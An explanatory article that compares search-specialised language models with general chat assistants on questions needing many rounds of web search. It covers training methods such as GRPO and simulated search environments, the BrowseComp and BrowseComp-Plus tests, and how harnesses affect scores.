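# Search-specialised language models and general chatbots for questions that take several rounds of search

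## Search-specialised systems, general assistants and the search loop

Without access to the web, a language model can answer only from what it learned in training, and it may reproduce that incorrectly. Developers can address this by giving a model extra training in finding information over many rounds of searching and reading, which makes it a search-specialised model. Alternatively, they can connect a search tool to a general assistant, a model trained for many kinds of work, such as Claude, Gemini or the GPT models in ChatGPT. Either kind of system can now spend minutes on a question, open dozens of pages and return an answer with its sources. The two kinds compete for the same users, and companies publish scores that seem to rank them.

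### A question that takes ten rounds

The Fields Medal is a prize for mathematicians aged 40 or under. Suppose someone asks which of the four 2014 winners had a doctoral adviser who had also won the medal, and where that adviser earned an undergraduate degree. One search will rarely answer this, because the four advisers appear on four different pages.

A model with a search tool starts by splitting the question into parts: who won, who advised each winner, which adviser has a medal, and where that adviser studied. Its first query returns the winners, Artur Avila, Manjul Bhargava, Martin Hairer and Maryam Mirzakhani. Four more queries return their advisers, Welington de Melo, Andrew Wiles, Jean-Pierre Eckmann and Curtis McMullen. Wiles looks like the answer because he is famous for proving Fermat's Last Theorem and articles about the 1998 ceremony mention an award to him. In the sixth round,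 the model opens the full list of medallists, which includes McMullen, for 1998, but not Wiles. In the seventh, it finds that Wiles was past 40 and received a special silver plaque instead.

The model drops Wiles and searches for McMullen's education. Many of the results mention Harvard, where McMullen took a doctorate and became a professor, but the question was about a first degree. In the ninth round the model opens McMullen's CV, which lists Williams College, and in the tenth it finds a second page that confirms this and stops. If it had stopped after five rounds, it might well have answered "Wiles", and if it had stopped after eight, "Harvard".

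In each round, the model reads the record so far, *h*, and writes some reasoning, *r*, about what it still needs, followed by an action, *a*, such as a query. Software outside the model carries out the action and returns text called an observation, *o*. The next round starts from *h* with *r*, *a* and *o* added. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit on rounds, time or text. Researchers call the complete record, including the answer, a trajectory.

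The search loop predates the current products. In WebGPT (2021), Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to search, follow links and quote passages in a text-only browser before it answered. In ReAct (2022), Shunyu Yao and colleagues prompted models to repeat a cycle of writing a thought, taking an action and reading the result. Most systems still follow this cycle.

In late 2026, OpenAI's developer documentation lists three actions for its web search tool: running a search, opening a page and finding text within a page. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Unveils Upgraded Gemini Deep Research Agent* describes much the same cycle for Google's system, which plans, searches, reviews the results, looks for gaps and searches again until it has enough for a report.

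### Model, tool, product and harness

People use "deep research" loosely for several things that can change independently of one another.

A search-specialised model is one whose training included deliberate practice at searching. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes a version built from a base model, the company's o3. OpenAI trained this version by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that turn out well) on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, and it learned to plan a search over many steps and to backtrack when a line of enquiry failed.

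A general assistant with a search tool has no such separate version, but its ordinary training may include a good deal of searching. The two kinds of model therefore differ in degree, and outsiders often can't tell how much search training a given model has had.

A deep research product is a service that uses one or more models. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's version proposes a research plan that the user can edit, shows its progress, accepts interruptions and delivers a report with a list of sources. OpenAI's *Research with ChatGPT* (2026) distinguishes deep research from ChatGPT's ordinary search by the kind of question each suits. It gives attendance at last summer's Olympics as a question for search, which takes seconds, and what influences attendance at large sporting events as a question for deep research, which may take 5 to 30 minutes.

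The harness is the software that runs the loop. It executes the searches, controls how much of each result the model receives and sets the limits. OpenAI's tool, for example, limits the model's context to 128,000 tokens during web search (a token is a word or part of a word), even if the model itself can handle more. By default, it also caps how much text the searches may return in one run. Developers can lift that cap for long research jobs that might otherwise stop early, and they can restrict the search to as many as 100 chosen domains.

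OpenAI's guide to its first deep research models shows how much of a product lies outside its main model. In ChatGPT, a second model such as GPT-4.1 asked the user clarifying questions and then rewrote the request as a longer, more detailed prompt before the research model began. Developers who called the research model directly through the API (the interface by which other software uses a model) got neither step, so the model started on whatever they had typed. The same research model could therefore handle a vague one-line question well in the app and badly through the API.

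Comparisons are hard to interpret when the model, its training and its tools all change at once. When OpenAI launched deep research, it reported a score of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects, against 9.1% for its earlier reasoning model o1. But OpenAI marked only the deep research score as obtained with a browser and Python code execution. The 17.5-point gap therefore combines the effects of a newer base model, search training and two tools, and OpenAI's table doesn't show how much each contributed.

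The Decoder, a German technology news site, made a related complaint about Google's charts for its 2026 research agent. Google had compared the agent with two general models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, although OpenAI had its own research agent, which then ran on GPT-5.2. Google had apparently left out GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's strongest model for search.

### Telling which one a service is

What a developer has to ask for and what appears on the bill are better guides to a system than its name.

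| Service | What the user or developer selects | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research (OpenAI, retired) | A model, plus at least one source of data to search | Search-specialised model |
| gpt-6.2-astra with web search (OpenAI) | A model and a search tool, as separate settings | General assistant with a search tool |
| Deep research in ChatGPT | A mode in the app, with a model that OpenAI can change | Deep research product |
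| deep-research-preview-04-2026 (Google) | An "agent", in place of a model | Deep research product for developers |
| Sonar Deep Research (Perplexity) | A "model", with its searches billed separately | Model and harness sold together |

Perplexity's entry is the easiest to misread, because it combines a model with search software but is described as a model. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, calls it a research-focused model on its sales page, *Sonar Deep Research*. The price includes $5 for every 1,000 searches, so a request that triggers 30 searches costs 15 cents for the searches. A model cannot run a search by itself, so customers are also paying for the software that does, and a test of Sonar tests both. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* makes this clearer, since the request has a field for an agent where one would expect the name of a model. With a model that anyone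 can download, the user gets only the model and has to supply the harness.

None of these clues shows whether the model inside had extra search training. Readers have to rely on the developer's description, which can be ambiguous. Haas and Basu Mallick wrote in *Build with Gemini Deep Research* that the "reasoning core" of Google's agent uses Gemini 3 Pro and "is specifically trained to reduce hallucinations" (invented facts) and to improve reports. This could mean that the agent uses a special version of Gemini 3 Pro made for research, which would be a search-specialised model. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East took it as a description of Gemini 3 Pro itself, which would mean the agent contains a general model.

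### How the boundary moved at OpenAI

OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025 as a ChatGPT feature for subscribers to its most expensive plan. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes the model as an early version of o3 "optimized for web browsing". In April the company added a cheaper, lightweight version based on o4-mini.

That summer OpenAI began selling both models to developers, as o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research. *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3* also announced that the ordinary o3, o3-pro and o4-mini could now search the web in the middle of their reasoning. Developers could choose between a model trained for research and its general version running a similar loop. o3-deep-research cost $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

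OpenAI's deep research switched from o3 and o4-mini to GPT-5.2 in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*. The update also added controls for searching particular websites and for interrupting a run. It is not clear from the report whether OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 any extra search training for the job. By late November 2026 the help page no longer named a model. OpenAI says there that the feature uses "the latest models" and that users may pick an older one.

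OpenAI ended its specialised line for developers on July 23, 2026, when it retired both deep research models and two older search models based on GPT-4o. Its list of retired models, *Deprecations*, shows that it gave notice on April 22 and named gpt-5.6-sol, a general model, as the substitute for both deep research models. The three months' notice followed OpenAI's policy, which promises at least six months for generally available models but only three for "specialized variants" such as o3-deep-research. Developers who build on a specialised model from OpenAI can therefore expect less time to replace it.

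For research that takes many steps, OpenAI currently recommends gpt-6.2-astra, another general model, at a high reasoning setting. One specialised search model remains, gpt-5-search-api, which OpenAI recommends only to developers who need to keep an older integration working. It is more limited than the general models, because it searches the web before every reply, whether or not the question calls for it, and lacks their domain filters and full source lists. The distinction between specialised and general tools has also become less clear within ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, paying users have had ChatGPT Work since July 2026, an agent for long tasks that also does research and writes reports, alongside deep research and ordinary search.

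### What Google, Perplexity and Anthropic run

Google has kept a separate research agent. The December 2025 version used Gemini 3 Pro. In April 2026, Google replaced it with two agents, the faster Deep Research and the more thorough Deep Research Max. According to Google's *Deep Research Max*, developers who use the agent get the same research infrastructure as the Gemini app, Google Search and the note-taking product NotebookLM.

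Perplexity, which built its business on AI search, uses other companies' models for much of this work. Çıtak (2026), in *Perplexity upgrades Deep Research tool with Claude Opus 4.5 integration*, reported in February that Perplexity's research tool had moved to an Anthropic model. Later that month, the company introduced Perplexity Computer, which divides a task among 19 models. Fortune (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.6 as the coordinator, Gemini for deep research and ChatGPT 5.2 for wide searches. A test comparing Perplexity with Claude may therefore compare the same Claude model in two harnesses.

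*How we built our multi-agent research system*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, describes the Research feature in the Claude app. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 planned the work and handed parts of it to several agents running Claude Sonnet 4, which searched in parallel. Both were general models, and the harness divided the work between them. Anthropic has since released newer models, including the two that Perplexity adopted.

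These product decisions don't show that general models have become better at searching than specialised ones. A company may retire a model because it costs too much to maintain or because the list of options confuses customers, and OpenAI usually gives some version of the second reason for such retirements. Its list of substitutes contains no accuracy figures. Even if gpt-5.6-sol beats o3-deep-research, it is a much newer model, so this would not show that search training had stopped being useful. Google's decision to keep a dedicated agent doesn't support the opposite claim, that specialised models search better.

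### BrowseComp

The accuracy figures companies publish often come from BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions that Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in April 2025. Several of the team, including Wei, Isa Fulford and Zhiqing Sun, had also built OpenAI's deep research.

The question writers started from a fact, such as the title of a paper, and described it through details that each fit many candidates but together fit only one. One published example asks for a paper from a particular conference over a span of six years, and the only other clues are where its first and fourth authors went to college. Finding the paper by brute force would mean looking up the education of thousands of researchers, but checking a proposed answer takes a few minutes. The Fields Medal question above would be far too easy for this test, since it has only four candidates and one query lists them all.

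The writers also screened for difficulty by checking that OpenAI's models of the time, including an early version of deep research, failed on each question, and that five simple searches did not bring up the answer on the first page of results. When other question writers tried the problems without AI help, they gave up on about 71% of them after two hours of searching. About one in seven of the answers they did find disagreed with the official one, so some official answers may be wrong or not unique.

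Every BrowseComp answer is short, such as a name, title or date, and a model judge compares it with the official one. This makes scoring easy and fairly consistent, but a system can earn full marks without writing a paragraph or citing a page that supports its answer.

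## Training a language model to search over many rounds

A system can do well on BrowseComp only if it keeps searching sensibly after its first dozen queries fail. Developers teach this mostly through practice. They produce hard questions with checkable answers, let the model attempt each one several times with a search tool, and reward the attempts that end in the right answer. They then adjust the model to make it more likely to search as it did in those attempts, and repeat with new questions.

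Search-R1 (2025), by Bowen Jin and colleagues, was an early and simple example of this training. The team gave small models from Qwen, Alibaba's family of downloadable models, a tool that searched a copy of Wikipedia. Whenever the model wrote a query, the software inserted the best-matching passages and the model continued writing. The model received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the official one and 0 otherwise. The team neither showed the model how to search nor graded its individual queries. Most of the questions needed only one or two Wikipedia pages, so they were far easier than BrowseComp's. Later projects have put much of their effort into making harder questions.

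### Writing the practice questions

Writing hard questions by hand is slow and expensive, so developers generate them with software. The usual method, as with BrowseComp, is to start from an answer and describe it with vague clues. These clues may also fit other answers. For example, "a mathematician born in the 1970s who won the Fields Medal in 2014" describes all four of that year's winners. If the official answer is Mirzakhani, a model that searches well and answers "Hairer" gets no reward, so training discourages a sound search.

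*Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to catch such questions. One model writes two or three vague clues about the answer, and a second, the attacker, looks for another answer that fits them all. If it finds one, a third model adds a clue that rules it out and the attacker tries again, for up to ten rounds. For the question above, the attacker might return Hairer, and the extra clue might be that the winner grew up in Tehran. The team also discards questions that leading models can answer without searching. Some bad questions still get through. When the team checked 100 finished questions by hand, fewer than 10 had an answer that clearly didn't match.

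*SearchArt* (2026), by a team at Huawei Cloud, focuses on making questions difficult. Its question writer starts from obscure people, places and things, because a model may already know the answer to a question about famous ones. An agent searches the web for facts about each and builds a network of how they are connected. The software then picks out parts of the network with long chains of connections, many branches and evidence scattered over many pages. Scattered evidence matters because a question with six clues is still easy if one page answers all six. A baseline model without tools, a baseline model with tools and a strong search agent then try each question in turn, which helps separate questions that need a long search from those that don't.

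### Turning rewards into a better model

In its simplest form, the training searches for the model that maximises

*J* = E[*R*(τ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

π is the model being trained, τ is a trajectory it produces, *R* is the reward, and E means the average over many questions and attempts. The second term measures how far the model has moved from a reference version, π₀, which is usually the model as it was when this stage began. The number β sets how heavily to penalise that movement. Without this penalty, a model can develop odd habits that happen to earn rewards.

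The reward arrives only at the end, after perhaps a hundred searches, so it isn't obvious which of them deserve the credit. A popular method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), avoids the problem by judging whole attempts. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt *i* receives a score, called its advantage, based on how it did relative to the others:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

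Suppose a model makes four attempts at the Fields Medal question from the previous section. The first ends with the answer Mirzakhani, McMullen and Williams College, and earns a reward of 1. The second gives Harvard, the third gives Wiles, and the fourth runs out of rounds, so all three earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and the others have about −0.58 each. The update makes the text the model wrote in the first attempt more likely and the text it wrote in the other three less likely.

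If three attempts had succeeded and one had failed, the successes would have scored +0.58 each and the failure −1.73. A rare success therefore has a larger effect than a common one. If all four had succeeded, or all four had failed, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question. Question writers care so much about difficulty because computing time spent on questions the model always or never solves is mostly wasted.

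The method is crude in that it gives the same advantage to everything the model writes in an attempt. A pointless query in a successful attempt becomes more likely, and five good rounds that end in the wrong answer, "Harvard", become less likely. These errors should partly cancel out over many questions, because useful queries appear more often in successful attempts. *SearchArt* adds a reward for the search process to the one for the answer.

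GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can change the model. Let ρ be the probability of an attempt under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The update maximises the average of

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A*)

minus the same β penalty as before, where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, an attempt with a positive advantage stops contributing once the model has become 1.2 times as likely to produce it. A single lucky search can't take over the training.

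Training also requires a way to judge whether an answer is right. Exact matching fails when the official answer is "Williams College" and the model writes "Williams, in Massachusetts". Zhu and colleagues use a fast, cheap model as the judge and pass uncertain cases to GPT-4.1. Long reports are harder to judge because they have no single correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* describes one approach, which scores reports against a rubric, a list of specific things a good report should contain. The rubrics change during training to include facts from the model's searches and reflect differences between its attempts, so that the scores still separate better reports from worse ones.

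### Why the web pages don't count

In a trajectory, the model writes the reasoning and queries, and the search tool returns the results. Training on all of this text in the same way would also teach the model to predict the wording of web pages, including pages that led to its own mistakes. This would waste training and could encourage the model to make up search results.

Developers therefore leave the retrieved text out of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. In the supervised training of Marco DeepResearch, where the model learns by imitating example trajectories, the loss is

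*L* = −Σ *m*ₜ log *P*(*x*ₜ | everything before *x*ₜ)

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *m*ₜ is 1 if the model wrote that token and 0 if it came from the instructions or a tool. The model still reads the search results, because they are part of "everything before *x*ₜ". It just isn't graded on reproducing them. In a round where the model writes 150 tokens and receives a 2,000-token page, leaving the page in would make it 93% of what the model was learning to write.

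Search-R1 tested the same idea in reinforcement learning. With the retrieved text left out, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged about 43% over seven sets of questions, against about 34% when the text counted. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

### Tongyi DeepResearch and the longer recipe

A small model that has never carried out a long search may fail every attempt at a hard question, which leaves reinforcement learning with nothing to reward. To avoid this, most developers first have a stronger model, the teacher, solve many questions, then train the small model to imitate the teacher's trajectories.

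Tongyi DeepResearch, which Alibaba's Tongyi Lab released in 2025, is the best-known open model built this way. It has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The lab started with a model that had not been trained to follow instructions. It trained this model first on a large body of machine-written examples of planning, tool use and decision-making, then on complete research trajectories, and finally by reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. The tools included web search, a page reader, Google Scholar and Python.

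In the Tongyi team's training, some attempts reached the length limit before giving an answer. Penalising all of these as failures could make training unstable, so the team left some out of the update. The team tested ideas cheaply on an offline copy of Wikipedia, but the full training used live web search, which is slow and expensive at this scale.

### DR Tulu 2

On December 1, 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released a model trained without a teacher model or the live web. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues report that they started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and trained it using only reinforcement learning.

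Live search had become the bottleneck in training. According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, a single attempt at a question often involves more than 100 searches, and a training run can involve about 10 million. Commercial search services charge for each query and limit the number per second, so beyond a certain point adding processors doesn't speed up training. Models can instead be trained to search a stored collection of documents, but earlier models trained that way had often done worse than those trained on the live web.

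Ai2's DR-Anything system builds training questions together with the documents the model will search. It starts with a collection of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or user queries. From each seed, a research agent explores the collection, gathers facts and writes a question along with a way to check the answer. The system then predicts what a model would search for when attempting that question, runs those searches once on the real web and stores the pages. During training, the model searches this stored copy. Ai2 built three such environments, for general web search, company filings and scientific literature, and trained the model in them one after another.

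These "simulated" environments use real pages and simulate only the search engine. An earlier Alibaba method, which The Decoder's *ZeroSearch* covered, went further and had a language model make up the search results.

Search fees came to $17.52 in simulation, for collecting the pages beforehand, and $4,548 on the live web. Neither amount includes the cost of the processors that run and train the model. The average attempt spent 0.8 seconds waiting for results in simulation, compared with 186 seconds on the live web. These savings made longer practice attempts affordable, so Ai2 allowed up to 150 tool calls per attempt, while some earlier open projects had allowed only 10.

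Chen and colleagues then tested whether training in simulation carried over to real searching. In tests on the live web, the untrained model averaged 27.5%, the model trained on the live web 35.4%, and the model trained in simulation 38.2%. The team concludes only that training in simulation did no worse, which is the safer reading of a 2.8-point difference.

The finished model, DR-Tulu2-4B, scored 44.6% on BrowseComp and averaged 49.3 over ten tests of web, financial and scientific research. The best earlier open research agent in the comparison, Tongyi DeepResearch with a second model to summarise pages, averaged 39.6. Qwen3.5-397B, a general model nearly 100 times the size of DR-Tulu2-4B and from the same family as its base model, averaged about 50.

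In the first of two experiments on what the model learns from its environment, the team kept the questions the same and changed only the documents. Training on the pages that DR-Anything had gathered worked better than training on a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, so the pages a model searches matter as well as the questions.

The second experiment compared retrievers, the software that picks which documents to return for a query. A dense retriever compares meanings, so it can find a page about a "physician" when the query says "doctor", while a weaker one relies more on shared words. The team was surprised to find that the model trained with a weaker retriever searched more persistently and did better on the live web. A likely explanation is that a good retriever often finds the right page at the first attempt, so the model gets little practice at rewording failed queries, and first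 queries often fail on the live web.

### Keeping a long search within the context

Models can read only a limited amount of text at once. DR Tulu 2 was trained with a context of 128,000 tokens and up to 150 tool calls. If the model makes all 150 calls and keeps every result in its context, it has room for about 850 tokens per call on average, but a single web page can be several times longer.

One remedy is for the model to take in less text. Goodtech's *DR Tulu 2* describes a model that reads pages through a kind of command line, with tools that show only the first lines of a page or the lines containing a given word. Other systems keep only the most recent rounds, or have the model summarise everything at intervals. Marco DeepResearch has an option called "Discard All". When an attempt is going badly, the harness deletes everything except the original question and the basic instructions,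 and the model starts again. This removes early mistakes, but also anything useful the model had found.

Lu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *LongSeeker*, trained a model to manage its own record. In each round, along with its next search, it can choose among five operations:

| Operation | Effect on the record | Use in the Fields Medal search |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | Leaves it as it is | After the first query, when there is little to tidy |
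| Compress | Replaces a run of rounds with a summary | Reduce five rounds to the four winners and their advisers |
| Snippet | Keeps an exact passage from a result and drops the rest | Keep the line of McMullen's CV that names Williams College |
| Delete | Removes a round completely | Drop a query that returned nothing useful |
| Rollback | Returns to an earlier point and leaves a note saying why | Abandon Wiles, noting that he received a plaque and not the medal |

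In principle Compress could do all of this, since it can replace the record with any text. But a model that rewrites a number or a name may get it wrong. With Snippet, the model only marks where the passage begins and ends, and the software copies it exactly. Without Rollback's note, the model might come across Wiles again ten rounds later and repeat the detour.

To teach these operations, the team had DeepSeek V3.2, a larger general model, use them to answer 10,000 questions. The team then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to imitate the resulting trajectories, without reinforcement learning. It describes filtering the trajectories only for the right format, so the model probably also learned from some searches that ended in wrong answers.

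LongSeeker scored 61.5% on BrowseComp, against 43.2% for Tongyi DeepResearch. LongSeeker's score comes from a sample of 200 questions, so chance alone could move it by about 7 points either way, much less than the gap. The cause of the gap is less clear because, although both models are the same size and belong to the same Qwen3 generation, they were trained on different questions with different teachers. Some of the 18 points may come from LongSeeker's teacher, DeepSeek V3.2. Isolating the effect of the five operations would require training the same model on the same questions without them.

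LongSeeker's score also limits Ai2's claim that DR Tulu 2 is the best open research agent on nine of its ten tests. LongSeeker's weights are also public, and it scored about 17 points higher than DR Tulu 2 on its sample of BrowseComp, one of the ten tests. Ai2's chart of accuracy and cost doesn't include LongSeeker among the open agents.

### How much the training adds

Testing a model before and after search training, with the same tools, is the clearest way to measure the training's effect. According to *DR Tulu* (2025), Ai2 trained the first DR Tulu from Qwen3-8B by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The model's public description, *DR Tulu 8B*, allows an unusually detailed comparison because it gives scores for the base model with a simple search setup, the base model in DR Tulu's full search loop, and the model after imitation training.

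| Test | Untrained, simple search | Untrained, search loop | Search loop after imitation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQAv2 | 40.4 | 57.2 | 72.3 |
| HealthBench | 16.5 | 5.9 | 38.1 |
| ResearchQA | 56.1 | 46.3 | 68.5 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 33.3 | 18.2 | 39.0 |
| SimpleQA | 52.6 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| 2Wiki | 18.9 | 44.0 | 66.5 |
| WebWalker | 8.8 | 27.9 | 31.9 |
| Average | 32.4 | 38.6 | 56.0 |

The search loop alone raised the average by about 6 points, and imitation training added about 17 more.

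The middle columns show that a search loop can make a small general model's answers worse if the model hasn't been trained to use it. Compared with the simpler setup, the loop improved the untrained model's results on the last three tests in the table, which have short answers, so the model could evidently use it to find facts. But the model wrote worse answers on HealthBench, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench, which ask for long ones. After imitation training, the model with the loop beat the simpler setup on every test.

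Le Fil IA's *DR Tulu 2* (2026), an AI-written French news summary, gives DR Tulu 2's average over the ten tests before training as 30.8. The final average of 49.3 is therefore a gain of 18.5 points, all from reinforcement learning.

The headline results for two other models are weaker evidence of what training adds. One of them, SearchArt-27B, was trained from Qwen3.5-27B and scored 70.06 on BrowseComp and 74.39 on its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH. It also scored 64.0 on WideSearch, 52.55 on DeepResearch Bench and 63.49 on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed set of documents. These are final scores, so they include what the base model could already do. That model is newer than the one behind the first DR Tulu and more than three times its size, and it would have scored well above zero without the extra training. The harness also helped by managing the context and, for reports, dividing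 the work into a planning phase and a writing phase.

Marco DeepResearch-8B has the same base model as the first DR Tulu, but Zhu and colleagues emphasise comparisons with other search-specialised models. They report that it beats others of its size on BrowseComp and, with up to 600 tool calls, matches or exceeds several 30-billion-parameter agents, including Tongyi DeepResearch. Not all of this performance comes from training. During a test, Marco also checks its candidate answers and keeps searching if they fail the check, which uses extra computing time on each question.

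### Small specialists and the strongest general models

The before-and-after results are good evidence that search training helps small models a great deal. But in DR Tulu 2's own comparison, Qwen3.5-397B, a very large general model, still scored slightly higher than the search-specialised model, and it was not the strongest general model available by December 2026. The comparison therefore doesn't support the conclusion that a search-specialised model is the best choice for hard searches.

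Some specialised models have beaten well-known general ones. Lu and colleagues report that LongSeeker outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on BrowseComp. The OpenResearcher project also used a stored collection of documents, and NVIDIA says in its documentation that training on the project's trajectories was enough for its small Nemotron Nano 3 to beat GPT-4.1 on research tests. But all three general models date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them with much stronger ones.

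General models, including the "untrained" ones above, may also have practised searching during their ordinary training. A comparison between a specialised model and a leading general assistant may therefore involve two search-trained models, one of which is far larger. If the general assistant does better, that doesn't show that search training is unnecessary.

A more informative test would give one of the strongest general models extra search training and compare it with the original, using the same tools and limits. OpenAI could have done this in 2025, when it made a research version of o3, but it published a comparison with the older o1 instead. A model that already searches well might gain much less than DR Tulu 2's 18.5 points, because it has fewer mistakes to correct. But BrowseComp-style questions can require so many rounds that even a small improvement in each round could add up.

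For someone choosing a system today, the stronger argument for the small models is cost. DR Tulu 2 came within a point of a model nearly 100 times its size, and anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. An organisation that needs to run thousands of routine searches, or has documents it can't send to an outside company, might accept a slightly lower score in exchange for running the model itself.

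## Setting up a fair comparison

An organisation that accepts a slightly lower score so that it can run its own model needs to know that the gap really is small. If one system scores 80% on a search test and another 75%, the 5-point gap may come from the model, or from a better search engine, a higher limit on searches or a more lenient judge. To attribute the gap to the model, a tester has to keep six other things the same. The examples below use the Fields Medal question, whose answer was Williams College.

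| What to keep equal | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Harness | One model gets the line of the CV it needs, while the other gets whole pages and runs out of room |
| Search engine | The same query returns McMullen's CV for one model and news from Harvard for the other |
| Documents | The CV goes offline between the two tests |
| Number of rounds | One model has to stop after 5 rounds and answers "Wiles" |
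| Token budget | One model can read and reason ten times as much as the other |
| Judge | One judge accepts "Williams, in Massachusetts" and the other doesn't |

This list applies to claims about models. Someone choosing between two finished products has good reason to test each as sold, including its harness, because that is what they would be buying. Such a test can show which product did better, but not whether search training was the reason.

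The harness is the hardest of the six to keep equal because it involves so many decisions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists several, including how the software builds the prompt, handles errors, shortens a long record and decides when to stop. In one of its examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. The model was the same both times, so the 9.5-point difference came from the harness.

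The experiments in *When Agents Fail* (2026) are a good template for a matched comparison. They test each of four models in four general-purpose harnesses. Every combination gets the same tasks, permissions, budgets and stopping conditions, and attempts each task four times. Each comparison changes only the model or only the harness. The harnesses keep their own prompts and ways of managing the context, because these are what distinguish them.

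### BrowseComp-Plus

A tester can't keep the documents the same for every system on the live web. Pages change, and search companies adjust their rankings without announcing it, so the same query may return different results a week later. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having every system search the same fixed corpus, a set of documents that doesn't change.

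The team started from BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, which came with answers but no list of supporting pages. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find pages that supported every clue. This failed for 124 questions. They dropped another 137 because they couldn't download all the pages o3 had cited, some of which didn't exist. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005, marking the passage that supported each clue and looking for better pages where o3's were inadequate. Of these questions, 830 passed.

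A collection of only useful pages would have made searching too easy, so the team added distractors. They had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler queries, ran those through Google and added the results to the collection. The finished corpus has 100,195 documents. On average, a question has 76 distractors and about 6 supporting documents, about 3 of which contain the answer.

With the documents fixed, the team could change the search engine alone. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25, an older method that matches words, and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares meanings. Changing the search engine could also change which model came first. With BM25, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-4.1 by 19.0% to 14.6%, but with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, GPT-4.1 won by 35.4% to 28.7%. Both models are long out of date, but the reversal means that a ranking obtained with one search engine may not hold with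 another.

A model's reasoning setting can matter just as much. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 24.9% on the low setting and 42.9% on the high one, and its searches per question rose from about 2 to 18. If a tester runs one model on high and another on low, that difference alone could determine which scores higher.

Because the students had marked the supporting documents, the team could also test finding evidence separately from understanding it. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when the team gave it all the supporting documents for each one, so most of its failures in the ordinary test came from not finding the right pages. Testers can't measure this on the live web because nobody has a complete list of the right pages.

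The fixed corpus also has drawbacks. It contains every answer, whereas on the web the page may be missing or out of date. The way questions were selected probably also made the test easier, since it removed those for which o3 could not find the evidence even when it had the answer.

The corpus is also tiny compared with the web. Chen and colleagues expanded it to about 9.8 million documents by adding millions of other pages, and concluded that its size made no difference to how systems ranked. But they tested this with only two models, neither of which had scored above 11% on the original corpus, so the result is weak evidence about models that now answer most of the questions.

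Other groups have made similar trade-offs. FutureSearch tests systems on a frozen copy of web pages, and DRBench Pro has a controlled setting for long reports.

### Three models in three harnesses

In *CORE* (November 2026), Vuong, Pham and colleagues at Qualcomm used BrowseComp-Plus to compare both models and harnesses. They tested two general models, GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and one search-specialised model, Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B. Each model answered all 830 questions in each of three harnesses: one adapted from Tongyi DeepResearch, one from the OpenResearcher project, and the team's own, called CORE.

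All three harnesses searched the same index (the searchable form of the documents), and GPT-5.5 judged every answer. Each model had the same version, settings and context limit in every harness.

The harnesses differ mainly in what the model gets to read:

- Tongyi's returns the opening of each matching passage, up to 512 tokens. If the model wants to read a document, GPT-5.1 reads it first and passes on the relevant evidence and a summary.
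- OpenResearcher's returns very short snippets. The model can then open a document about 50 lines at a time or look for a word in it.
- CORE picks 300 candidate passages, scores them again with a second ranking model and returns only the best-matching snippet from each of the top ten. It replaces snippets the model has already seen with a short reference, and the model can ask for more of the text around a snippet.

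The table gives the percentage of questions each combination answered correctly. The last row and column give the gap between the best and worst scores, in points.

| Model | Tongyi harness | OpenResearcher harness | CORE harness | Gap between harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.70 | 91.45 | 94.94 | 10.24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.71 | 80.72 | 87.11 | 9.40 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B | 65.66 | 79.88 | 80.12 | 14.46 |
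| Gap between models | 19.04 | 11.57 | 14.82 | |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 9 to 14 points, and changing the model within a harness moved the score by 12 to 19, so the model mattered somewhat more. The three models ranked in the same order in every harness, but comparing models in different harnesses could reverse that order. Qwen3.8-27B in the CORE harness scored higher than GPT-5.4 in Tongyi's, although GPT-5.4 was clearly better whenever both used the same harness.

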